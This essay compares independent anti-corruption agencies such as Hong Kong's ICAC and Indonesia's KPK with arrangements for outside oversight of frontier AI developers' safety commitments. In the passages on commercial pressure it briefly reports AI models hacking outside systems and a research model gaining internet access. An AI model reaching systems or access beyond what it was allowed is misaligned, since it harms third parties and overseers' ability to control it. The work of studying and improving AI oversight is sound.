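# Lessons from independent anti-corruption agencies for external oversight of AI developers

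## What anti-corruption agencies do, and what AI developers have promised

An anti-corruption agency is a specialised public body, separate from the ordinary police, that investigates corruption and often also works to prevent it and educate the public. Many governments have created one since the 1970s, usually because the existing police or ministries could not credibly investigate themselves. The best-known example is Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which began work in 1974. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar difficulty. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold them back under certain conditions, but competition and investors push them to release quickly. Outside bodies have started to check those promises. Few writers have compared the two kinds of oversight, so the lessons for AI are nearly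 always inferences, some much stronger than others.

### The police office that came before the ICAC

For more than twenty years the Hong Kong police investigated corruption themselves, including corruption in their own ranks. Hui (2014), in *Combating Corruption*, dates their specialist unit to 1948, while Blair-Kerr (1973), the judge who reviewed it, dates it to 1952 in *Second Report of the Commission of Inquiry*. By 1973 the unit was called the Anti-Corruption Office. An Assistant Commissioner of Police ran it, serving police officers carried out its investigations, and a Target Committee under the Deputy Commissioner of Police decided which complaints deserved further work. The committee included some members from outside the force, and Blair-Kerr, who attended one meeting, did not consider it a rubber stamp.

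In 1973 the office was investigating Peter Godber, a chief superintendent who, by ICAC's figure, controlled assets of over HK$4.3 million, nearly six times his total net salary since 1952. The bribery law then required the Attorney General to let a suspect explain his wealth before any prosecution, so Godber learned of the case on 4 June and had until 11 June to answer. On 8 June he left for England via Singapore, using a police officer's airport permit to bypass immigration control, according to ICAC's *Godber's Downfall*. Students then led a mass rally in Victoria Park to demand his return.

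Blair-Kerr found no sign that colleagues had helped Godber escape. The office had investigated him for about two years, acting on information from the Commissioner of Police. It dropped the case at one stage for lack of evidence and reopened it when better information arrived in April 1973. Godber was able to escape because the law required that he be warned, nobody watched him, and a secrecy rule kept the people who handled airport permits from learning about the investigation.

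The office's wider record was poor, though. A new Prevention of Bribery Ordinance gave investigators much stronger powers in May 1971, but the number of people charged barely changed. The office brought corruption charges against 39 people in 1969, 39 in 1970, 37 in 1971 and 48 in 1972. It also referred 91 officials for possible discipline in 1972, and the government dismissed four that year.

Some of the causes had nothing to do with where the office sat. It had 39 inspectors for 54 posts. The Attorney General's staff were, in Blair-Kerr's view, too cautious about authorising searches. And bribery is hard to prove anywhere, because both parties to a bribe are content with it and neither complains. (Conviction counts are a doubtful yardstick in any case. Singapore's bureau, which stood outside the police and had the better reputation, secured 12 convictions in 1967, against Hong Kong's 39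 in 1972, though Singapore was also the smaller place.)

Other causes arose because the investigators belonged to the police force. They served about two years and then went back to ordinary duty, possibly under a superior they had investigated. Police officers called each other "one of ourselves". Of the 401 signed complaints of corruption in 1972, 164 concerned the police, almost as many as concerned all other government departments combined. Informants told Blair-Kerr of a local saying that compared corruption to a bus, which an officer could get on or run alongside but should never stand in front of. They also told him that the organisers tested new recruits by leaving money in their desks, and that a recruit who failed to report the first sum was afraid to report anything afterwards.

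Blair-Kerr gave these arguments limited weight. He thought a large force could arrange its postings so that nobody served under an officer they had investigated, and that group loyalty became a serious obstacle only if corruption was already widespread in the force, which he declined to judge. He also doubted that people would bring more information to a new body. The police had received 422 corruption complaints in eleven months of 1961, while a civilian advisory committee that repeatedly appealed for complaints had received 28. The Commissioner of Police argued against a new body, saying that Hong Kong had no trained investigators outside his force and that a small bureau could hardly investigate itself if it became corrupt. Blair-Kerr accepted the first point and had nothing to add to the second.

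He made no firm recommendation. Hui and Lo, both ICAC staff, credit him in *Combating Corruption in Hong Kong* with proposing an independent agency, but a paper for the colony's Executive Council, *Anti-Corruption Commission* (1973), confirms that he did not feel able to recommend either course. He did write that the public had lost confidence in the police's ability to investigate corruption impartially, and that the government could hardly keep resisting the demand for separation if it could solve the practical problems. The Governor, Murray MacLehose, announced a separate commission on 17 October 1973 and called public confidence the conclusive argument.

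The in-house office's main failure was that it could not win the public's trust. It may have been honest, but it had no way to show it. The same problem applies fairly directly to AI companies. An internal safety team may be capable and sincere, but outsiders cannot tell it from one that is neither. The Hong Kong evidence gives less support to the claim that an outside body will find out more. Blair-Kerr, who had read many of the files, thought no one could predict how the public would respond to a new agency.

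### The ICAC and its three departments

The ICAC opened on 15 February 1974 and took over the police office's cases, Godber's among them. He came back to stand trial and in 1975 received a four-year prison sentence. Under the *Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance*, the Commissioner who heads the agency took direction from the Governor and from nobody else; the Chief Executive of Hong Kong now stands in the Governor's place. ICAC has about 1,400 staff, most of them in three departments:

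- The Operations Department investigates. It takes reports from the public and can examine bank accounts, search premises and arrest suspects, in most cases (arrest is the main exception) with a court's authority.
- The Corruption Prevention Department studies how government offices work and looks for procedures that invite bribes. It may advise an office to shorten its queues or narrow its officials' discretion, so that there is less to pay for. Private companies can ask for the same advice free of charge.
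- The Community Relations Department teaches the public about corruption and tries to win its support. Its regional offices also take complaints, and the ICAC has worked with a television station on drama series that draw on real cases.

The ICAC investigates cases, but the Department of Justice decides which ones to prosecute, so that no one stands trial on the investigators' judgment alone.

Hong Kong gave the ICAC responsibility for both detection and prevention, although Blair-Kerr had advised against combining them in one agency. *Anti-Corruption Commissions*, a chapter of guidance from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), treats the combination as the main reason for the agency's success. Investigators learn how a bribe came about, and their colleagues in prevention then change the procedure that made it possible. Hong Kong went on to become one of the least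 corrupt places in the world, though how much of that change the ICAC caused is a separate question. Its example suggests that a body that investigates AI companies' broken promises should also use what it learns to change how companies test and release models. This inference is tentative because it rests on one success.

### How the model spread, and what independence came to mean

The Australian state of New South Wales set up its own version of Hong Kong's ICAC in the late 1980s, and other governments copied the model through the 1990s and 2000s. Botswana and Malawi did so in the 1990s. In 2000, Lithuania removed its Special Investigations Service from government control and made it accountable to the president and parliament. The Philippines gave the job to an ombudsman with power to prosecute. These bodies fitted awkwardly into existing constitutions. Ng and Gray (2024) point out that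 a commission with investigative and partly judicial powers belongs to none of the three usual branches of government, and that critics have worried from the beginning about a "second police force".

Most of the agencies modelled on Hong Kong's disappointed. OSCE blames a lack of money and of any coherent strategy linking enforcement to prevention, and notes that Hong Kong had honest courts from the start, but many of its imitators did not. It also cites the fraud specialist Alan Doig, who found that many countries had created agencies without first working out what problem they were meant to solve. Australian states have had such commissions for 35 years, but Ng (2026) reports that nobody had compared their designs in a comprehensive empirical study.

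The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention against Corruption in 2003, and nearly every state has since joined it. Article 6 requires each state to have one or more bodies to prevent corruption. Article 36 requires a body or specialised persons to fight it through law enforcement. Under both articles, the state must grant them "the necessary independence" to work free from undue influence, and must provide trained staff and resources. Neither article explains how to secure that independence, and both let each state fit it to its own legal system. A specialised unit inside the police can count, so a state does not need to create a new agency. The old Hong Kong office might therefore have met the structural requirement, and the dispute would have been over how much independence was necessary.

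In November 2012, heads of anti-corruption agencies and other experts met in Jakarta and agreed on sixteen nonbinding principles for such agencies, known as the Jakarta Statement. The statement recommends that a constitution or statute make the agency permanent and that the appointment process produce an impartial head. The government should be able to remove the head only by a procedure comparable to the one that protects a chief justice. Under the principles, the agency should also hire and dismiss its own staff and manage its own budget, with adequate and reliable funding. Its head and staff should be immune from lawsuits over work within their mandate. In return, the agency should publish a report at least once a year and be accountable to outside bodies.

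Most of this concerns formal independence, meaning legal protection from interference. Actual independence is an agency's freedom in practice to pursue powerful targets, whatever the law says. The ICAC shows how much the two can differ. Its ordinance, as it stood in 1987, let the Governor appoint the Commissioner on any terms he thought fit and give him orders, which falls well short of the Jakarta principles. Yet in the late 1980s the ICAC arrested the Deputy Director of Public Prosecutions, who had approved prosecutions in its cases, and it sought advice from private lawyers because the government's prosecutors worked with him. Lo, who describes the case, worked at the ICAC for 28 years and is not a neutral source, but the official was convicted. Weak formal protection is still risky. According to the OSCE, commissions that answered only to a president generally failed against high-level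 corruption.

### What AI developers have promised

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out research. A safety commitment is a frontier developer's promise to test, secure, report on or hold back a model under given conditions. Some commitments are voluntary, and the law makes others binding.

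At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document setting out the developer's commitments and the risk levels that trigger them. For instance, a framework might require the company to add safeguards before release if tests show that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

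An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits whether it kept its commitments. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access like an employee's. Oversight body is the broader term for any outside body, public or private, whose job is to check safety commitments. Some may have coercive power, the legal power to compel documents, testimony or entry without consent. The ICAC has this power, while an evaluator who works by invitation does not.

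Checking the Seoul promise takes at least four facts: where the company set its threshold, how it tested the model, what the tests showed, and what the company then did. The company produces all four, and this is the closest parallel with corruption, where the people who know about a bribe are the ones who took part in it. The parallel is strong because it depends only on who runs the tests, not on anyone's motives. AI is easier to investigate in some ways. Tests leave records, which a cash bribe does not, and outsiders can run their own tests once a company releases a model. Neither advantage helps much when a company uses a model only internally and describes it to no one.

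The party being overseen also gains from concealment. A corrupt official who is exposed can go to prison, and a developer that discloses a bad test result may have to delay a product while a rival releases one. The developer's incentive is an example of commercial pressure, the pull of revenue, competition and investors toward weakening a commitment or the body that checks it. The comparison is looser here because breaking a voluntary promise is usually not a crime, and a developer, unlike a bribe-taker, can also profit from a reputation for candour.

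An organisation under oversight can also influence its overseer. In 1968 Hong Kong's Attorney General favoured a separate anti-corruption office, but the Commissioner of Police asked for three or four more years for his own unit to prove itself. An advisory committee agreed to leave the unit with him, and the government postponed any review until the new bribery law had been in force for three years. Godber fled before then. *We need a new anti-corruption commissioner* (2026), an opinion article in The Point on Australia's national commission, reports that research finds governments often abuse their power to appoint, fund and oversee anti-corruption agencies in order to avoid scrutiny. An AI developer has similar power if it chooses and pays its evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see. The comparison is weaker for a public agency with its own budget and legal powers, which needs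 much less from the company.

Such influence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Capture needs no bribe, and unlike open interference, such as a budget cut, it changes the overseer's own judgment. It can start small. The recruit's silence about the money in his desk made every later report harder, and an evaluator who softens one finding to keep its access would be taking a similar first step. This comparison is a conjecture based on similar incentives, and Blair-Kerr's account of the recruits was itself based on hearsay.

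## Who checks AI developers' safety commitments today

As of December 2026, no U.S. federal law gives an outside body the right to test a frontier developer's models. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has gone further and can demand access to a model itself. Congress has not passed any of the three stronger proposals before it.

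### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the December list of signatories has SpaceX in its place). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are missing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

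- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep it from breaking into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

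The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

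The company writes the standards, and the auditor arrives up to a month before they are in place. For the first few weeks, the auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against, and it could end up helping its client write them. The reported terms also give the auditor no right to particular records, models or staff, so each company will presumably settle access in a contract.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The task force has used tougher language, but the accord gives it no penalty to impose. In October the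 task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders about this weakness with Consumer Reports and other organisations. They said that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

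The nearest match in Hong Kong is the Target Committee inside the police, whose outside members did not prevent the loss of public confidence. An auditor chosen by the company could likewise do honest work and still fail to win public confidence. This inference is only moderately strong, because companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors mostly rely on those audits. However, financial auditors follow standards that their clients did not write and that are backed by law. The accord provides neither independent standards nor legal backing.

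### State laws built on the companies' own documents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which gives the state some information about systems the public never sees.

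Under California's SB 53, the outside checker is the state's Office of Emergency Services, which reads what companies send but has no power to inspect their models. Companies must comply with the law, and the Attorney General can seek fines, but no outside audit is required. The law's most unusual feature is that a company can break the law by violating its own safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

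New York's RAISE Act is much like California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports, which gives New York something closer to a dedicated overseer than California has. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

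The reasoning behind this design is called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave the public exposed. SB 53 tries to address this by requiring companies to produce evidence now. Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies then verify what they disclose.

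California's oversight so far relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they do. Ziosi et al. conclude that the state still needs to get better at evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has basic choices left to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be, since companies will have little to violate if their frameworks contain little detail.

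The report's list of contributors also suggests how few people work on these questions. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but they mean the state and the companies are recruiting from the same group of people.

### What the frameworks commit a company to do

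SB 53 and the accord both depend heavily on what companies have written down. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, then at the research group SaferAI, published scores for the frameworks of twelve developers. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every company on every criterion, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgments so that others could check them.

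Under the criteria, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a certain score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and pair it with a measurable level of protection. If a model reaches the danger level, the safeguards must reach the protection level. If they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they do. Stating the accepted risk openly also lets outsiders notice if the company later raises it.

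Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

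The figures on independent oversight are worse:

- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The remaining companies scored nothing.
- Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.
- On governance as a whole the median was 20%, but a company with the best practices of its peers would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap in any of the four areas.

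One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer for the wide gap is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas risk analysis for AI may need methods that nobody has developed yet. If so, the gap is hard to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough. Its reasons for not doing so probably have more to do with cost, speed or a dislike of constraint.

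These scores rate companies' written frameworks, not how well the companies follow them. The scoring also involved subjective judgment, and the benchmark was an earlier proposal from a group led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the study. A reader who rejects that benchmark can set aside the exact percentages, but the quotations are harder to dismiss.

An investigator needs a rule that makes clear what counts as a violation. Hong Kong's investigators could compare Godber's assets with his salary and require him to explain the difference. An AI developer's promise to pause "as appropriate" gives an auditor no such comparison to make. This inference from corruption to AI is strong because it depends on what counts as a violation and requires no assumption about anyone's motives. Even an auditor who saw every test result and email might still be unable to say whether the company had kept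 its promise.

### Commitments under commercial pressure

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions, without a clear justification. Few outsiders can tell whether a change is a sensible update or a weaker commitment unless the company publishes a list of changes and its reasons. SB 53 now helps by requiring a large developer to publish its justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

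Two leading frameworks now explicitly take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Under the clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, its commitment now depends partly on what the least careful company in the market does.

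Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the security measures the policy required. The 2026 version removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

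A company may well be right that pausing does little good if its rivals take its place. The difficulty for an overseer is that the company makes this judgment about itself when keeping its promise has become expensive, and any company in that position could say the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure their own risk against their competitors', they can all lower their standards together.

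Pressure can also weaken a safety commitment without changing its wording. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No investigator with legal powers has published a finding on this, and the report does not establish that OpenAI broke a written commitment. It does suggest that people inside the company saw a problem long before outsiders could.

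Companies can also influence the body that checks them, sometimes before it exists. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim saw the draft as a victory of business interests over safety concerns, but that is an opinion about motive, and a company can have honest reasons to prefer a lighter law. Hong Kong's Commissioner of Police may have been equally sincere when he asked for more time for his own unit, but his request helped to delay a separate agency for years. The two cases are fairly similar because in both the organisation under scrutiny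 had expertise that lawmakers needed.

There is also evidence on the other side, most of it from OpenAI. Reuters reported that in September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, since Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

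These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue, which counts against the view that a developer will always put the product first. They are weaker evidence that safety commitments bind developers. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a written rule required that response or executives used their discretion. OpenAI also made these decisions while it faced intense criticism over its models' hacking, so public attention may explain them better than the framework does. If so, OpenAI could become less restrained once that attention fades.

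### What the European AI Office can do

The EU AI Act sets duties from outside the company. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on request, though the Act exempts free and open-source models that do not pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

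A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The EU therefore receives much the same kind of document as California, but has more say over its contents.

The AI Office can also demand information from a developer. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its interface or to its source code. The Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

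Of the arrangements now in force, the European AI Office's coercive powers come closest to the ICAC's. However, its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and the ICAC earned its reputation by using its powers against senior people. Many anti-corruption agencies have had good laws but achieved little, so the European law alone is weak evidence that the AI Office will confront a large developer.

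### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have moved more slowly. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Three current proposals would create a real overseer.

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three bills, grew out of a broad discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The July version, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, used the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and counted later substantial modifications of a model toward the total. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the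 new version. According to Targeted News Service, three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them, and the main differences are these:

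| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A licensing process, with approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

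The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them. Testing before internal use would cover the systems that outsiders currently know least about. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

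The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, a power that neither rival bill includes. CAISI could require a company to set and stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

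Schiff argued in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, and wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them. The MONITOR Act, like FRONTIER, would give the testing to verification organisations outside government. The record of anti-corruption agencies offers little guidance on whether that would work, because they are public bodies whose investigators are public employees. Their record is much more relevant to the SAFE AI Act.

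It also raises a doubt about the FRONTIER Act. An official who can block a model but has no binding standard to apply has wide discretion over a decision worth billions of dollars to the company. The ICAC's prevention staff advise government offices to narrow this kind of discretion because it gives people a reason to offer bribes. Lobbying is a likelier danger than bribery here, but the reasoning still largely applies, because a published standard makes it easier for officials to resist pressure and for everyone else to see when they have given in.

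Timing may be the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the system would start in July 2028. Hong Kong's separate anti-corruption commission opened four months after the Governor announced it in October 1973. But the territory was small, the Governor had no elected legislature to persuade, and the commission inherited cases from the police office. An AI regulator would first have to develop many of its tests and standards, so some delay is reasonable. During that time, the companies' auditors would still work under contracts with the companies.

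## Who appoints the overseer, and who can remove it

The head of an anti-corruption agency usually decides which complaints its investigators pursue, signs the summonses and approves requests for search warrants. Whoever chooses that person, or can end their career, therefore has some influence over every case, usually without having to give an order that a court or journalist could find. For example, a head who hopes for a second term may postpone an awkward case.

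Control over staff has much the same effect. Indonesia's national police used to lend investigators to the country's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK). According to Nicola and Rohman's (2023) assessment for Transparency International Indonesia, the police withdrew dozens of them while the KPK was investigating a police contract for driving simulators.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

Asia's two best-known agencies have little formal protection from the head of government. The ICAC's Commissioner answers only to Hong Kong's Chief Executive. Since 1997 the Chief Executive has also nominated the Commissioner, whom the central government in Beijing appoints and can remove. Singapore's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and its director reports to the Prime Minister.

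Singapore has an unusual safeguard for its anti-corruption bureau. If the Prime Minister refuses to let the bureau investigate someone, the constitution allows the director to go ahead with the agreement of the President, whom the public elects separately. The President can also refuse to appoint or dismiss a director. But these powers date from 1991, long after the bureau had earned its reputation, so they can't explain that reputation.

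The usual explanation is that Singapore's leaders wanted the bureau to work. An agency with the Prime Minister's backing can stand up to a police chief or a minister. In 2023 Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong agreed to a formal investigation of his transport minister, S. Iswaran, who pleaded guilty the following year and went to prison.

But nearly everyone the bureau investigates ranks below the Prime Minister, to whom it reports. Its record is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a Prime Minister were the suspect, and a less honest Prime Minister could inherit the same arrangement. The OSCE found that commissions answering only to a president generally failed against high-level corruption, which suggests that Singapore is the exception.

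AI companies have similar reporting lines. A safety team that answers to the chief executive may be able to restrain a careless product group if the chief executive supports it, but it is poorly placed to challenge the chief executive's own decision to release a model. This inference is strong because it depends only on who reports to whom.

### Indonesia's KPK and the law of 2019

Indonesia set up the KPK in 2002 because the public did not trust the police or prosecutors to deal with corruption. The KPK appointed its own staff, could tap phones without outside approval and belonged to no ministry. By September 2019 it had lost only one of more than 500 prosecutions, according to Indonesia at Melbourne (2019), a University of Melbourne blog. It had pursued about two dozen members of the parliament then sitting.

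The KPK's independence was never complete. Agus Rahardjo, who chaired it from 2015 to 2019, later said that President Joko Widodo had asked him around 2017 to stop a case against the speaker of parliament. Widodo denied it. At the time, the law barred the KPK from dropping a case once it had named a suspect, to stop suspects from buying their way out. The rule also protected the chairman, who could truthfully say that he had no power to drop the case.

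On 17 September 2019 parliament passed Law 19, after debating it behind closed doors without the KPK. Only 107 legislators were in the room, well short of the 281 needed for a quorum, though a deputy speaker claimed that 289 had voted, some of them through messaging apps. The official reasons were weak coordination with the police and prosecutors, ethical violations by KPK staff and overlapping powers. The law made five main changes:

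- It placed the KPK in the executive branch, while still calling it independent.
- It created a five-member Supervisory Board, which had to approve wiretaps, searches and seizures. The law gave the board no criteria for these decisions and no firm deadline. The president appointed the first members without a selection process or a vote in parliament.
- It let the board write the KPK's ethics code, judge violations of it and evaluate the KPK's leaders every year.
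- It turned the staff into civil servants, whom the government could transfer to other agencies.
- It allowed the KPK to drop any case that it did not finish within two years.

Law 19 kept the open selection process for the KPK's five leaders. The president and parliament had just used that process to choose Firli Bahuri, a police officer, as chairman. Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption* (2020) recounts that he had received an ethics sanction in an earlier job at the KPK for meeting a provincial governor under investigation. About 500 employees signed a declaration against his nomination. He took over in December 2019.

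The new board's power over warrants affected an investigation almost at once. In January 2020 the KPK arrested an election commissioner suspected of taking a bribe from Harun Masiku, a politician in the president's party. Investigators then tried to search the party's offices but failed, because the board had not approved the warrant. Masiku disappeared and was still a fugitive nearly four years later.

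In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the approval requirement, so the KPK only had to notify the board. But the change in staff status went ahead the same year. Employees had to pass a test of loyalty to the state and its ideology, and the KPK dismissed 57 who failed, some of them senior. Indonesia's human rights commission found that the test had violated their rights, and its ombudsman found maladministration, but the KPK would not reconsider. The national police then offered the same people jobs, which seems inconsistent with serious doubts about their loyalty.

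By late 2023 the interference was harder to see. The magazine *Tempo*, citing sources in the KPK, reported that its leaders were putting off cases in several ministries until after the 2024 election and were reluctant to sign summonses. When investigators wanted to question the transport minister again, the summons disappeared from the KPK's internal system. These reports rest on anonymous sources, but they show how an agency with its powers largely intact can still fail to use them.

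### How much the 2019 law explains

Transparency International Indonesia scored the KPK shortly before the law and again in 2023. In both years the KPK did worst on staff and budget or on independence, and every score fell:

| Area | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and status | 83% | 28% |
| Staff and budget | 67% | 56% |
| Accountability and integrity | 78% | 61% |
| Detection, investigation and prosecution | 83% | 61% |
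| Prevention, education and outreach | 88% | 81% |
| Cooperation and external relations | 83% | 58% |
| Overall | 80% | 57% |

For the 2023 assessment, researchers rated 50 indicators as high, medium or low. They used documents, interviews and group discussions, and sought the views of more than 100 people, including KPK staff, police, legislators and campaigners.

The percentages are based on few indicators. Independence and enforcement (the row on detection, investigation and prosecution) have nine indicators each, and each indicator is worth at most two points. In points, independence fell from 15 out of 18 to 5, and enforcement fell from 15 to 11. Four indicators dropping by one level each would account for the whole fall in enforcement.

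The independence score also had to fall, more or less by definition, because its indicators include the KPK's legal status and the way its leaders are chosen. It confirms that the law removed protections, but enforcement is the better test of whether losing them did any harm. (The assessment also puts the KPK's "actual performance" at 41%, but it seems to have mixed up the rows of a table. Its own points give 62.5% for performance, and 41% for outside conditions such as legal independence.)

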